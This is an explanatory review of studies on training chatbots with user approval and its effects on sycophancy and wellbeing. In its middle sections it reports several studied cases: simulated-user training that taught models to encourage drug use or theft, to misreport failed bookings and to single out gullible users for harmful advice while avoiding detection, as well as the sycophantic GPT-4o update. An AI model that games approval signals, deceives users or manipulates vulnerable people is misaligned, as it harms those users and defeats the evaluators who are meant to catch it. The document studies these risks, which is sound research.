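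Both heart-trained versions asked roughly half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. In an example from Han and colleagues, a user said the day was going badly. The baseline reply ended by asking what was on the user's mind. The reply that scored higher left out that question, said that tough times were temporary and offered a list of resources. People in that position would differ on whether they wanted the list or the question.

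The goodbyes also show that training for approval and training for engagement can encourage different behaviour. This chatbot learned to wrap conversations up, though people often worry that one trained to please will try to prolong them. Rewarding longer sessions would have pushed the same model to keep users talking.

The extra hearts were concentrated in role-play, relationship support, and casual chat and companionship. An average across all conversations therefore understates the training's effect in conversations about users' feelings. Those are also the conversations where an effect on wellbeing is most plausible, but the experiment didn't measure wellbeing. Han and colleagues counted hearts and computed reward scores. They didn't ask users how they were doing or whether the advice had helped. They used retention only to choose the signal and didn't report how it differed between the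 three versions.

### Training on simulated users

Meta's chatbot had rewards for helpfulness and safety to hold it back. Williams and colleagues studied a harsher case, in which approval is the only reward and users sometimes approve of things that are bad for them. Repeatedly releasing such a chatbot to real people would have been costly and possibly unethical, so they simulated the users with language models. The training loop works like this:

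1. A language model writes a large number of opening situations, such as a message from someone who is tempted to go back to using drugs.
2. The chatbot, a small Llama model that has already had safety training, replies. In two of the four settings the user then answers and the conversation continues.
3. Another language model plays the user and rates the chatbot's messages.
4. The researchers treat the best-rated conversations as thumbs-up examples and the worst-rated as thumbs-down examples.
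5. An update makes replies like the first group more likely and replies like the second group less likely.
6. The updated chatbot starts again from the second step, until its ratings stop rising.

For the update, the researchers used a method called Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which can learn from separate thumbs-up and thumbs-down examples.

| Setting | What the simulated users rewarded | What the chatbot learned |
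|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style chat | support for something harmful they wanted to do | to encourage drug use, violence or theft, sometimes with practical tips |
| Booking a trip | no mention of an error | to claim success, discourage the trip or carry on as if nothing had failed |
| Advice on a risky first step, such as trying smoking | a chat in which they took the step and enjoyed it | to leave out the drawbacks, so that more of them took it |
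| Political questions | agreement | to agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The original model behaved well in most of these situations, although it already tended to agree with users about politics. The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and then became more extreme. This surprised the researchers, because their method can only reinforce replies that the model already produces. If one acceptable reply is slightly less discouraging than another and gets a better rating, the next round starts from a slightly less discouraging chatbot. Problematic behaviour also increased in Google's open-weight Gemma models, including one with 27 billion parameters.

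Williams and colleagues also let a trained therapy chatbot write out its reasoning before replying. In that reasoning, the chatbot almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, even when that required misreading what the user had written. Such text may not reflect how a model arrives at its answer, so it is weak evidence of anything like an intention to manipulate. But reasoning first almost never stopped the chatbot from giving harmful advice, which suggests that asking a model to reflect before it replies is an unreliable safeguard.

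### When two users in a hundred reward bad advice

Few people would approve of a therapist encouraging them to relapse, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with two kinds of user. They called users "gameable" if harmful replies could win their approval, and the opening messages described these users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The other users came across as independent and rated sound advice more highly.

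Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The researchers also showed one trained model two messages that differed only in how they described the user's character, and it gave harmful encouragement in one case and suitable advice in the other. Chatbots still learned to treat gameable users differently in this way when nothing in the messages stated that those users were gullible.

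To see why such a small group matters, suppose every user gives +1 to the kind of reply they like and −1 to the other kind.

| What the chatbot does | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Encourages everyone | −0.96 |
| Gives everyone sound advice | +0.96 |
| Encourages the gameable 2% and advises the rest | +1.00 |

A chatbot that couldn't tell the two groups apart would do best by giving everyone sound advice. Once it can recognise the gameable users, it can gain the last 0.04 by treating them differently, without losing anything with the other users. The majority's good judgement therefore doesn't protect the minority. Averages also hide the problem, because at least 98 of every 100 conversations look fine. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity mostly did not detect the change.

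The same reasoning suggests that feedback from users is riskier than feedback from paid annotators. A model usually has no information about the annotator who will score its reply, so it can exploit only weaknesses that annotators tend to share. Users reveal a lot about themselves in conversation, so a model could also exploit weaknesses particular to one user.

Safeguards only partly worked. Mixing in ordinary safety examples, which made up as much as three quarters of the training data in some runs, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. The researchers had another model remove harmful conversations before each update, which often helped. In the booking setting, though, this led the chatbot to stop lying about a completed booking and discourage the trip instead, which is harder to spot.

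Williams and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment is artificial. They designed the simulated users to reward bad behaviour, so the experiment can't show how many real people do so. They say the feedback isn't representative of real users in every setting but is plausible for certain minorities of users. They call the risky-step setting unrealistic. They expected manipulation to get worse in longer conversations, but when they tried up to ten turns, training became unstable and harmful behaviour did not increase significantly. The closest evidence from real people is a study by Wen and co-authors, which they cite. It found that training on human ratings can lead a model to mislead its raters about factual and coding questions.

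Nothing in Meta's results resembles the simulated therapist's behaviour. This is somewhat reassuring about a small approval weight balanced by other rewards, but Han and colleagues looked at averages and at samples of replies, which could easily miss a pattern confined to 2% of users.

### Do people prefer to be agreed with?

Simulated users approve of whatever their designers choose. Whether real approval pushes a chatbot towards flattery depends on what real people pick. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for an answer in HH-RLHF, a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic in which crowdworkers chose the more helpful of two replies. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of replies on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's own views. They then estimated how much each feature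 mattered:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + a₂₃f₂₃))

Each f is 1 if reply A has more of the feature, −1 if reply B does and 0 if they are equal. Each a is the estimated importance of its feature. This is the Bradley-Terry formula again, with a sum of named features in place of a single reward gap. It predicted the crowdworkers' choices 71% of the time, about as well as a large reward model trained on the same data.

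Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors of which reply crowdworkers preferred, but no single feature changed a reply's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points when the others were held constant. The crowdworkers also preferred truthful replies, so training on their preferences encourages flattery mainly where agreement and truth conflict.

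To test such conflicts directly, the researchers collected 266 common misconceptions and, for each, compared a correction that explained the user's mistake with a persuasive endorsement of it. The crowdworkers usually chose the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder to recognise. The reward model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2 also usually scored the explained correction higher, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the endorsement higher 45% of the time. When the correction came without an explanation, the model scored the endorsement higher 95% of the time.

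The test was deliberately difficult, because a reward model had picked each persuasive reply from 4,096 attempts. The crowdworkers couldn't look anything up and didn't hold the mistaken belief themselves. Their errors therefore show that people can be persuaded by a well-argued falsehood, which is a different weakness from enjoying flattery.

### Counting agreement only when it is unwarranted

A preference for agreeable replies isn't necessarily a preference for sycophancy, because a user who says the Earth orbits the Sun should get agreement. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study at Meta, made this distinction by having a language model judge how well supported each of the user's claims was, then place each reply on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit endorsement. The study applied this method to HH-RLHF and two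 other sets of human choices, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment.

The gap in the table is the share of comparisons in which the preferred reply was more agreeable, minus the share in which it was less agreeable. The last column gives the same difference for unwarranted agreement, which means failing to challenge a claim that needed challenging.

| Dataset | Who chose | More agreeable | Equal | Less agreeable | Gap | Gap, unwarranted only |
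|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | crowdworkers playing the user | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 10.6 points | 2.3 points |
| Chatbot Arena | real users comparing replies | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 8.6 points | 2.0 points |
| Community Alignment | annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 1.5 points | 0.1 points |

The gaps were often largest where agreement was right. For well-supported factual claims, for instance, they were 14.5 points in HH-RLHF, 14.2 in Chatbot Arena and 4.1 in Community Alignment. The preferred reply was also less likely to challenge a claim that deserved support, by 2.5 points in HH-RLHF, 4.1 in Chatbot Arena and 0.7 in Community Alignment. So part of people's preference for agreeable replies is a reasonable dislike of being wrongly contradicted.

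In Chatbot Arena, however, users who made an invalid claim about a moral or interpersonal matter favoured the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points, compared with 3.4 points in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Chatbot Arena's voters are real users judging replies to their own messages, so of the three datasets it most closely resembles thumbs-up feedback in a product. A person who has treated a friend badly and wants reassurance may reward a chatbot for telling them they did nothing wrong.

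Preferences for agreeable replies were also generally stronger when the user sounded defensive or seemed to want validation. Chatbot Arena users who had made an invalid claim and invited criticism slightly preferred the less agreeable reply, by 3.5 points. How a company recruits its raters and frames the question can therefore change what a reward model learns.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that their results weaken the simple account that annotators generally prefer agreement and so teach models to flatter. That seems right, but the results don't show that training on these choices is safe. Preferred and rejected replies differed little in unwarranted agreement mainly because the two replies were alike in this respect in at least 80% of comparisons, and such pairs give a reward model little information about flattery. Among the pairs that did differ, people preferred the reply with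 unwarranted agreement about 58% of the time in HH-RLHF and 55% in Chatbot Arena, while choices in Community Alignment were almost even.

A preference of 58% is close to the 60% in the earlier example, where training with a light penalty for drift turned a mild preference into a strong habit. But the 58% may not reflect a preference for agreement itself, since the more agreeable reply might also have been clearer or better written. Sharma and colleagues adjusted for many such differences but didn't distinguish warranted from unwarranted agreement. The Meta study made that distinction but didn't adjust for other differences. Both suggest a modest preference for agreement in HH-RLHF, but neither measures the preference for unwarranted agreement after adjustment, which is the number a developer would need.

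The automated grader adds uncertainty too, because it probably overstates how common unwarranted agreement is. It matched the majority view of three human judges on 92% of 299 test replies, and whenever it differed, it had flagged agreement that the majority thought acceptable. This should affect the gaps between preferred and rejected replies less, because the grader scored both in the same way.

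The Meta study examined human choices but didn't train any models on them, so it doesn't show what a reward model does in training. Sharma and colleagues examined both stages for Claude 2 and got mixed results. When its reward model picked the best of up to 32 replies, two kinds of sycophancy became less common: changing an answer to fit the user's guess, and repeating a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. But during the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, repeating the user's mistake became more common, and so did tailoring feedback on an argument to whether the user liked it.

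Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so human ratings at that stage can't be its only source, but the reward model didn't remove it. When the researchers added a request for truthful answers to the conversation given to the reward model, it selected less sycophantic replies. The model could evidently detect flattery to some degree, and had been scoring it higher than an honest user would want.

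### When a model does the grading

Developers can replace some human ratings with scores from a language model that grades replies against written criteria, known as a rubric. Users no longer provide those ratings, but the rubric can still favour replies that please them. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested this with 20 admirable-sounding values, including supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. They asked Claude Opus to write a rubric for each, without mentioning sycophancy. The rubric for social harmony rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

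The researchers trained two copies of a small Llama model for each of 20 values, one with a rubric that emphasised the value and one with a rubric that emphasised its opposite. After 1,000 training steps, the first group showed unwarranted agreement in 39.9% of test replies on average and the second in 36.9%. The gap of 2.95 percentage points is small, but it was in the same direction for all 20 values and was largest for supportiveness, at 6.0 points. The average gap grew steadily, from 0.3 points after ten steps to 1.7 after 500, and was still growing when training stopped.

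A model trained with a neutral rubric scored 37.9%, so emphasising a value added only about two points to a problem that was already common. The researchers had picked these 20 values because they seemed likely to favour sycophancy. When they tried 20 values chosen at random, the gaps went in both directions. The experiment shows that a well-intentioned rubric can teach a model to agree too readily and that more training can make the problem worse, but not how often this happens in commercial training.

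Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a larger effect that involved no training. They gave 14 existing models a one-paragraph profile of a fictional user, followed by a message written for that user to elicit agreement. The profile raised unwarranted agreement by 7.0 points on average, while someone else's profile made little difference. The rise ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o mini. Fictional users reveal themselves more plainly than real ones, so the effect in ordinary use may be smaller. But many chatbots now remember details about their users, and a model would need such details to treat a susceptible user differently, as the simulated therapist did.

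### Training for warmth

The clearest change in Meta's heart-trained chatbot was its warmer tone. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested whether a developer can change a model's tone without changing anything else. They had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations to be warmer while keeping their meaning and facts. They then trained five models, from a small Llama to GPT-4o, to imitate the rewritten replies.

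The warm models made more mistakes than the original models on questions about medicine, general knowledge, common falsehoods and conspiracy theories. The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35% depending on the task, and the warm models' were 7.4 percentage points higher on average. The increase was largest on medical questions, at 8.6 points. The researchers also added personal remarks or mistaken guesses to the same questions.

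| What the user's message contained | Extra errors by the warm models |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 points |
| The question and an expression of sadness | 11.9 points |
| The question and an expression of admiration for the chatbot | 5.2 points |
| The question and a wrong answer the user believed | 11.0 points |
| The question, a wrong belief and an expression of emotion | 12.1 points |

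The loss of accuracy was greatest when users were sad or mistaken. Anger and happiness made no significant difference to it. The researchers suggest that the problem may come from human conversation. People often soften the truth to protect a relationship, so warm language may tend to appear alongside agreement in the text that models learn from.

Several checks support the conclusion that warmth caused the errors. The researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style, and their error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. The warm models wrote shorter replies, but their error rates were still 7.0 points higher after adjusting for length. They hadn't simply become less capable, since they did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, apart from the smallest model, which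 did worse on one test.

However, Ibrahim and colleagues did not train on hearts or thumbs-up from users, and nothing in their training rewarded accuracy. A company might avoid much of the loss of accuracy by rewarding warmth and accuracy together, which the researchers list as a possible remedy. Messages that combine sadness with a factual question may also be rare in practice.

It is therefore plausible but untested that training on hearts makes a chatbot's tone warmer, and that the warmer tone leads to more errors. Meta's heart-trained versions did become less helpful, and factual errors may explain part of that loss. It could equally have come from the missing follow-up questions, the goodbyes or the diluted helpfulness reward. Meta could test this fairly easily by putting the same factual questions to all three versions of its chatbot, with and without a sentence in which the user sounds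 sad.

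## What approval-seeking chatbots do to the people who use them

Meta's experiment varied the weight given to user approval but didn't measure wellbeing. Other teams have studied later steps between optimisation and wellbeing. Some gave people chatbots that differed in flattery or warmth, regardless of what had caused the difference. Others varied what people talked about with a chatbot, or recorded how they used one.

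### One conversation with a flattering adviser

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments on the effects of flattery, with 2,405 participants in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being in one of four dilemmas adapted from a Reddit forum where people ask strangers whether they have behaved badly. The forum had decided that the person was in the wrong, and participants read a reply that either agreed with the forum or endorsed the person's actions. In the third experiment, participants discussed a real conflict from their own past with a chatbot for eight rounds. The chatbot either endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial models do or tended to disapprove of them.

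The table shows the estimated effect of flattery, in points on scales from 1 to 7.

| Outcome | Imagined dilemma, tone also varied (804 people) | Imagined dilemma, stated source also varied (801) | Own conflict, live chat (800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in being right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the advice | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
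| Trust in the adviser's competence | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Wish to return for similar advice | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Repair meant apologising, trying to improve the situation or changing one's own behaviour. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those given critical advice apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those given flattering advice. Yet people rated the flattering advice as better and were more inclined to seek more of it. A company that trained on thumbs-up ratings or return visits would therefore tend to favour replies that left users less willing to repair their relationships.

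A warm, human-like tone made no significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to repair the relationship. Warm wording may therefore do little harm to people's judgement unless it comes with unwarranted endorsement, as it did in the models that Ibrahim and colleagues trained. This matters for interpreting Meta's experiment, where training on hearts mostly changed the chatbot's tone. Participants trusted advice less when they were told it came from an AI rather than a person, but it influenced them just as much.

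The experiments had no neutral condition because people often took neutral replies as approval, so the results can't show how much of each gap comes from flattery making people surer of themselves and how much from criticism making them less sure. In the live chats, no outsider judged the real conflicts, so some participants who came away believing they were right may have been right. Making peace also isn't always good for someone, for instance if their partner treats them badly. The imagined dilemmas had a clear verdict but didn't involve participants' own relationships.

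Cheng and colleagues show that a chatbot's approval-seeking itself distorts people's judgement of their own conduct. They didn't measure wellbeing, and they asked about intentions straight after a single session. A woman who doesn't apologise to her sister this week may apologise next week, or the two may stop speaking for years. Only the long estrangement would be likely to affect her life satisfaction much.

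The team also tested how often 11 commercial and open models endorse users' actions. On 2,000 posts where the forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time on average. The study's headline figure, that models affirm users 49% more often than humans do, is apparently a gap in percentage points, because the human rate on those posts was zero by design and a relative increase from zero can't be calculated.

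For statements about harmful or dishonest actions, the average endorsement rate was 47% among replies that explicitly took a side. Typically about 1,430 of 6,560 replies did, so roughly one reply in ten was a clear endorsement. The models tested included GPT-4o and Llama 3, and newer ones may behave differently.

### Four weeks with a warmer chatbot

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) studied whether people tire of a friendly chatbot or come to depend on it, which a single conversation can't show. For four weeks, 2,028 British adults talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday. The researchers came mainly from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body.

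The researchers controlled the chatbot's behaviour with a steering vector, a learned pattern of numbers that they added to the model's internal activity as it wrote. Adding the full pattern made the chatbot joke, express emotions, claim to have had experiences and show interest in the user as a friend might. Subtracting it made the chatbot cold and formal. Each participant used one of five versions spanning these extremes, with the warmer ones called relationship-seeking and the colder ones relationship-avoiding. The researchers also randomly assigned people to discuss either personal matters or British policy debates, and gave half of the chatbots access to earlier conversations.

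| Measure, on a scale from 0 to 100 | Warmer versions compared with colder ones |
|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 |
| How likeable it was | +5.4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (not significant) |
| How positive users felt after a chat | +2.5 |
| How well users felt understood | +10.3 |
| Sadness when the week's conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |

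Over the month, the warmer versions' advantage in engagement shrank from 11 points in the first conversation to 4 in the twentieth, because people grew tired of them and began to like the colder versions more. A developer relying on first impressions would therefore overestimate how much people want a chatbot to act like a friend. Asking users after a month would still have favoured the warmer versions, but by less. Asking about helpfulness would have made more difference, because users found the two kinds equally helpful from the start.

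People's attachment grew as their enjoyment declined. Sadness at the end of conversations rose over the month in every group, and slightly faster with the warmer versions, although most of the rise came in the last week, when participants were about to lose access. Kirk and colleagues interpret this using a distinction from addiction research between liking something and wanting it. They accept that excitement also fades in healthy friendships while attachment deepens. But people felt less understood as the weeks passed, so they worry that the growing attachment didn't reflect a better relationship.

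A test of behaviour gave less clear results. At the end, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44% did. The rate was highest for a moderately warm version but also raised for the coldest, so the warmer and colder groups didn't differ significantly overall.

The researchers also looked for individuals who wanted the chatbot more while liking it less. They put 23% of participants in this group and estimated that one more person would join it for every 23 people given a warmer chatbot instead of a colder one. When they compared warm chatbots used for personal conversations with cold ones used for politics, the estimate was one more person for every 11. These figures need some caution because random variation in people's answers would put some people in the group by chance, and the test looked for an effect in only one direction, which makes statistical significance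 easier to reach.

None of this measurably affected wellbeing. The researchers combined standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety and general wellbeing into an emotional health score, and questionnaires on loneliness and social contact into a social health score. The warmer versions changed emotional health by 0.00 standard deviations (95% range −0.05 to +0.05) and social health by 0.04 for the better (−0.02 to +0.10). A month of use at this level is therefore unlikely to harm emotional health, on average, by as much as leaving Facebook improves it (0.06). However, people who are strongly attached to a companion chatbot may talk to it for much longer than ten minutes a day.

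The topic mattered more than the chatbot's manner. People who discussed personal matters ended the month with emotional health 0.06 standard deviations worse than those who discussed politics. To find out whether the personal conversations did harm or the political ones helped, Kirk and colleagues compared both groups with 1,506 people who had only one conversation. The personal group fared about the same as these people, while the political group fared 0.09 standard deviations better. This suggests that confiding in a chatbot did no damage but took the place of something more useful. This comparison is weaker than the others because the researchers didn't randomly assign people to the one-conversation group.

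The trial therefore shows that the behaviour creates attachment, but not that it reduces wellbeing. It didn't test training on approval, though it does show what such training might favour. Engagement, attachment and the wish for future companionship all peaked at moderate warmth, 0.5 on a scale where 1 is the full steering pattern, and fell at the extreme. When the researchers scored 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 on the same scale, models had become warmer each year, and the typical 2025 model was at about 0.3. A company that optimises for how engaging users find its chatbot would probably settle near the level that also produces the most attachment. It would have little reason to go further, because users dislike excessive warmth.

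### Advice that people follow without feeling better

Flattering advice can do lasting damage only if people act on it. In a study led by the same institute, *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (2025), Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues asked 2,302 British adults to talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a randomly chosen control group discussed hobbies. About 95% completed a follow-up survey two to three weeks later.

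In that survey, 76% of the advice group said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 60% of the hobby group. People followed advice with serious consequences about as often as trivial advice. Even among those who rated their problem as very severe, 62% said they had followed it. These figures are self-reported, and some participants may have wanted to please the researchers. People also don't accept everything a chatbot tells them. *Tailored to you* (2026), a longitudinal study of personalised models, cites an experiment by Landes and co-authors in which people rarely adopted moral advice from an AI when its justification was poor. That offers limited protection against sycophancy, since a flattering reply can also be well argued.

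Luettgau and colleagues combined several questionnaires into a single wellbeing score. Right after the conversation, the advice group scored 0.09 lower than the hobby group, but by the follow-up the difference was only 0.02 (95% range −0.07 to +0.04). Wellbeing had risen briefly after the hobby chats, then returned roughly to where it started. People who followed the advice improved more than people who didn't, but this was just as true of people who followed suggestions about a hobby. Perhaps people who are ready to make changes both follow advice, whatever its source, and feel better.

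The researchers also checked for harm to individuals and found that between 6% and 8% of participants moved into the clinical range for depression or anxiety, or got noticeably worse, at similar rates in every group. Without the hobby group for comparison, readers could easily have blamed the advice for these declines.

Both groups used the same chatbot, so the trial compares two uses of it and can't show how either group would have fared with no chatbot or with advice from a friend. Anderson and colleagues cite the trial to argue that training for short-term approval fails people's wellbeing, but it provides little support for that claim. The trial's researchers didn't vary how sycophantic the chatbot was, and an automated rating of its sycophancy had no clear relationship with whether people followed its advice. When they split that rating into parts, people who received more flattery and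 validation were more likely to follow the advice. However, this analysis was exploratory, and people who seek validation may just be more inclined to follow advice.

The trial also filtered out harmful replies before participants saw them. The filter removed only 0.09% of the chatbot's messages, and without it 22 of the 2,302 participants would have seen at least one harmful reply. That is reassuring about everyday questions in a short conversation, but the filter checked for dangerous advice and might not catch a reply that wrongly tells someone they have nothing to apologise for.

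Cheng and colleagues found that flattery changes what people intend to do about a conflict, and this trial found that people often act on what a chatbot tells them. Together, these findings make it plausible that sycophancy damages real relationships. To test this, researchers could repeat the live-chat experiment and ask a month later whether the two people in each conflict had made up, preferably by asking both of them.

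### The OpenAI and MIT trial

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. Seven of the researchers worked at the MIT Media Lab and four at OpenAI. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice prompted to be more expressive and responsive. They also randomly assigned each person to discuss anything they liked, a set personal question each day or a set impersonal one.

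The trial's comparisons between assigned groups are experimental, but those between light and heavy users are not, because participants chose how long to talk beyond the minimum. The table shows some of the experimental results. Loneliness is scored from 1 to 4 and the other two scales from 1 to 5, and a negative number means an improvement.

| Comparison | Loneliness | Emotional dependence on the chatbot | Problematic use |
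|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral voice against text | −0.04 | −0.07 | −0.03 |
| Engaging voice against text | −0.03 | −0.11 | −0.04 |
| Personal questions against free choice | +0.03 | −0.06 | −0.03 |

All of these differences are statistically significant but tiny. Users of the engaging voice had the lowest dependence relative to text users, contrary to the expectation that a more emotionally expressive chatbot makes people more dependent.

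However, the table compares people as if they had all used the chatbot for the same length of time, but people with the engaging voice talked for 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for those using text. If an expressive voice encourages people to talk for longer, and talking for longer makes them more dependent, then adjusting for time removes part of the harm that the voice causes. A company deciding whether to release the voice would need the comparison without this adjustment. The adjustment also means that random assignment no longer fully protects the figures from bias.

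People who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended the month lonelier, socialised less, and scored higher on emotional dependence and problematic use. As with social media, unhappiness may lead people to use the chatbot more. The analysis adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, but not for later events such as a break-up, which could increase both their loneliness and their time with the chatbot.

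Average loneliness fell very slightly over the four weeks, but so did the time people spent with others. Fang and colleagues point out that they had no group without a chatbot, so the season or the holidays could have caused either change. They also cite earlier studies in which even short-term chatbot use reduced loneliness, which fits the brief lift in mood that the British trials found. Better evidence of a lasting benefit would require comparing chatbot users with people who spent the same time on something else, such as ringing a friend.

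The trial cannot show whether training on approval is harmful, because it varied voice and topic but not flattery or the reward used in training. Its experimental results are about product design, and its best-known result is a correlation with use.

### Approval of risky conversations with Claude

In experiments, researchers decide in advance what people will talk about and for how long. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) instead analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with the chatbot Claude, in which people chose what to discuss and for how long. Two of the paper's four authors worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude. An automated system rated the conversations, so researchers didn't have to read them.

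The researchers looked for what they call disempowerment potential, the risk that a conversation leaves someone with false beliefs, value judgements that aren't really their own, or actions that don't fit their values. In their example, a person is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. A chatbot might convince her that the forest is only scrubland, press her to put economic growth ahead of nature when she doesn't truly think so, or draft a public comment for her that doesn't express her position. A transcript rarely shows what a person believed beforehand or did afterwards, so the researchers could usually assess only the potential for disempowerment.

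The severe forms were rare. The most common, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, or fewer than 1,500 in the whole sample. About one in 300 conversations showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, and disempowerment potential was more common in those conversations. The problem was concentrated in conversations about relationships, lifestyle and health. Claude confirmed elaborate stories of persecution in some conversations, and in others wrote romantic messages word for word and told users how many hours to wait before sending them.

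Users who left feedback gave a thumbs-up to conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential more often than to the average conversation, for all three kinds of risk. This is the most direct evidence from a real product that an approval signal can reward conversations that may be bad for the user. A preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies also sometimes ranked the riskier reply higher.

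Sharma, McCain and colleagues offer two interpretations of the thumbs-up result. Short-term ratings may be flawed because people approve of things they would later regret. Or people may have a lasting wish to defer to someone else, which isn't necessarily a mistake. Plenty of people would rather have a message written for them and would still say so a year later. The researchers state that deferring to a chatbot is harmful only if it leads to false beliefs or to choices that don't fit the person's values.

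The topic of conversation may also explain part of the result. In Meta's experiment, the extra hearts were concentrated in companionship and relationship support, and flagged Claude conversations were most common in similar areas. If users give more thumbs-ups in emotional conversations generally, risky conversations would get more than average even if the risk itself didn't raise their ratings. Comparing ratings for risky and safe conversations on the same topic would help settle this.

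The study found some signs of regret. A few users who had sent messages drafted by Claude came back and complained that the words weren't theirs, with phrases such as "it wasn't me". A rating given when the draft first appeared couldn't have reflected that regret. These cases support the first interpretation, but nobody knows how many other users sent similar messages and were glad they had.

Among conversations with user feedback, the share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential also appeared to rise between late 2024 and late 2025, particularly after May 2025. The researchers mention that different people may have begun leaving feedback, or that users may have come to trust AI more, so the rise does not prove that training on approval was making Claude worse. The study measured neither wellbeing nor the effect of any change in training. It found that approval and a risk to users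 occur together, which makes the harm more plausible but does not establish its cause.

### Harm to a few people

The four-week trials studied general populations in fairly short daily conversations, so they could easily miss rare but severe harm. Anderson and colleagues describe press reports of people who developed delusions over days or weeks of intense conversation while a chatbot kept affirming what they believed. Families described lost sleep, withdrawal from friends and, in some cases, involuntary hospital treatment. These reports can't show how often this happens, or whether the person would have become ill anyway. But a chatbot could plausibly make a delusion worse by constantly affirming it.

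Trials of this size can't rule it out. If a trial follows 2,000 people and none has such a crisis, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 670, or about 150,000 people among a hundred million users. Researchers can't ethically recruit people at high risk of psychosis and assign some to a flattering chatbot, so the evidence on this group will probably have to come from medical records, company data and case studies.

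The same affirmation may help other vulnerable people, or at least feel helpful to them. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) draws on 3,600 Reddit posts and about 140,000 comments from the second half of 2025, collected using search terms related to sycophancy. Some people dealing with trauma, mental illness or isolation deliberately sought affirming replies and valued the support. Others described the validation as addictive, and one person with health anxiety complained that ChatGPT made it worse by supplying illness statistics on request. By the researchers' rough keyword count, about 1.4% of the discussion concerned addiction.

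Posts like these are the weakest evidence on effects, because people choose whether to write them and can't know how they would have felt with a different chatbot. Noshin and colleagues use them to argue that companies shouldn't remove sycophancy entirely. The posts show that some people want comfort, but a chatbot can comfort someone without endorsing a false belief. Cheng and colleagues varied tone and endorsement separately and found that only endorsement changed people's judgement. A trial with the same design could test whether warmth without unwarranted agreement gives lonely or distressed users the support they want.

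## The ChatGPT update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released a ChatGPT update that it had trained partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It withdrew the update within days because the chatbot had become too sycophantic. This is the best documented case of a model trained on a reweighted reward passing its company's tests and then failing after release. OpenAI published two accounts of what went wrong, and New York Times reporters later interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, some of them anonymously.

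The update changed GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The rollout began on 24 April and finished the next day. When one user jokingly proposed opening a café that served soggy cereal, the chatbot replied that the idea had potential, according to the Times investigation *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025). OpenAI acknowledged that the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

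Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI edited the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

### What changed in training

In that first statement, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. The longer account, published on 2 May, lists several changes, including better use of user feedback, improvements to memory and fresher data. One change was a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been restraining sycophancy. It hasn't disclosed what the primary signal measured or how much weight each signal had.

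OpenAI often tests adjustments separately before combining them, and each change in this update had looked beneficial on its own. A made-up example shows how such changes can favour flattery when combined. Suppose a candid reply's total reward is 0.10 higher than a flattering one's, and one change narrows the gap by 0.06 and another by 0.05. The candid reply still scores higher with either change alone, but the flattering reply scores 0.01 higher with both.

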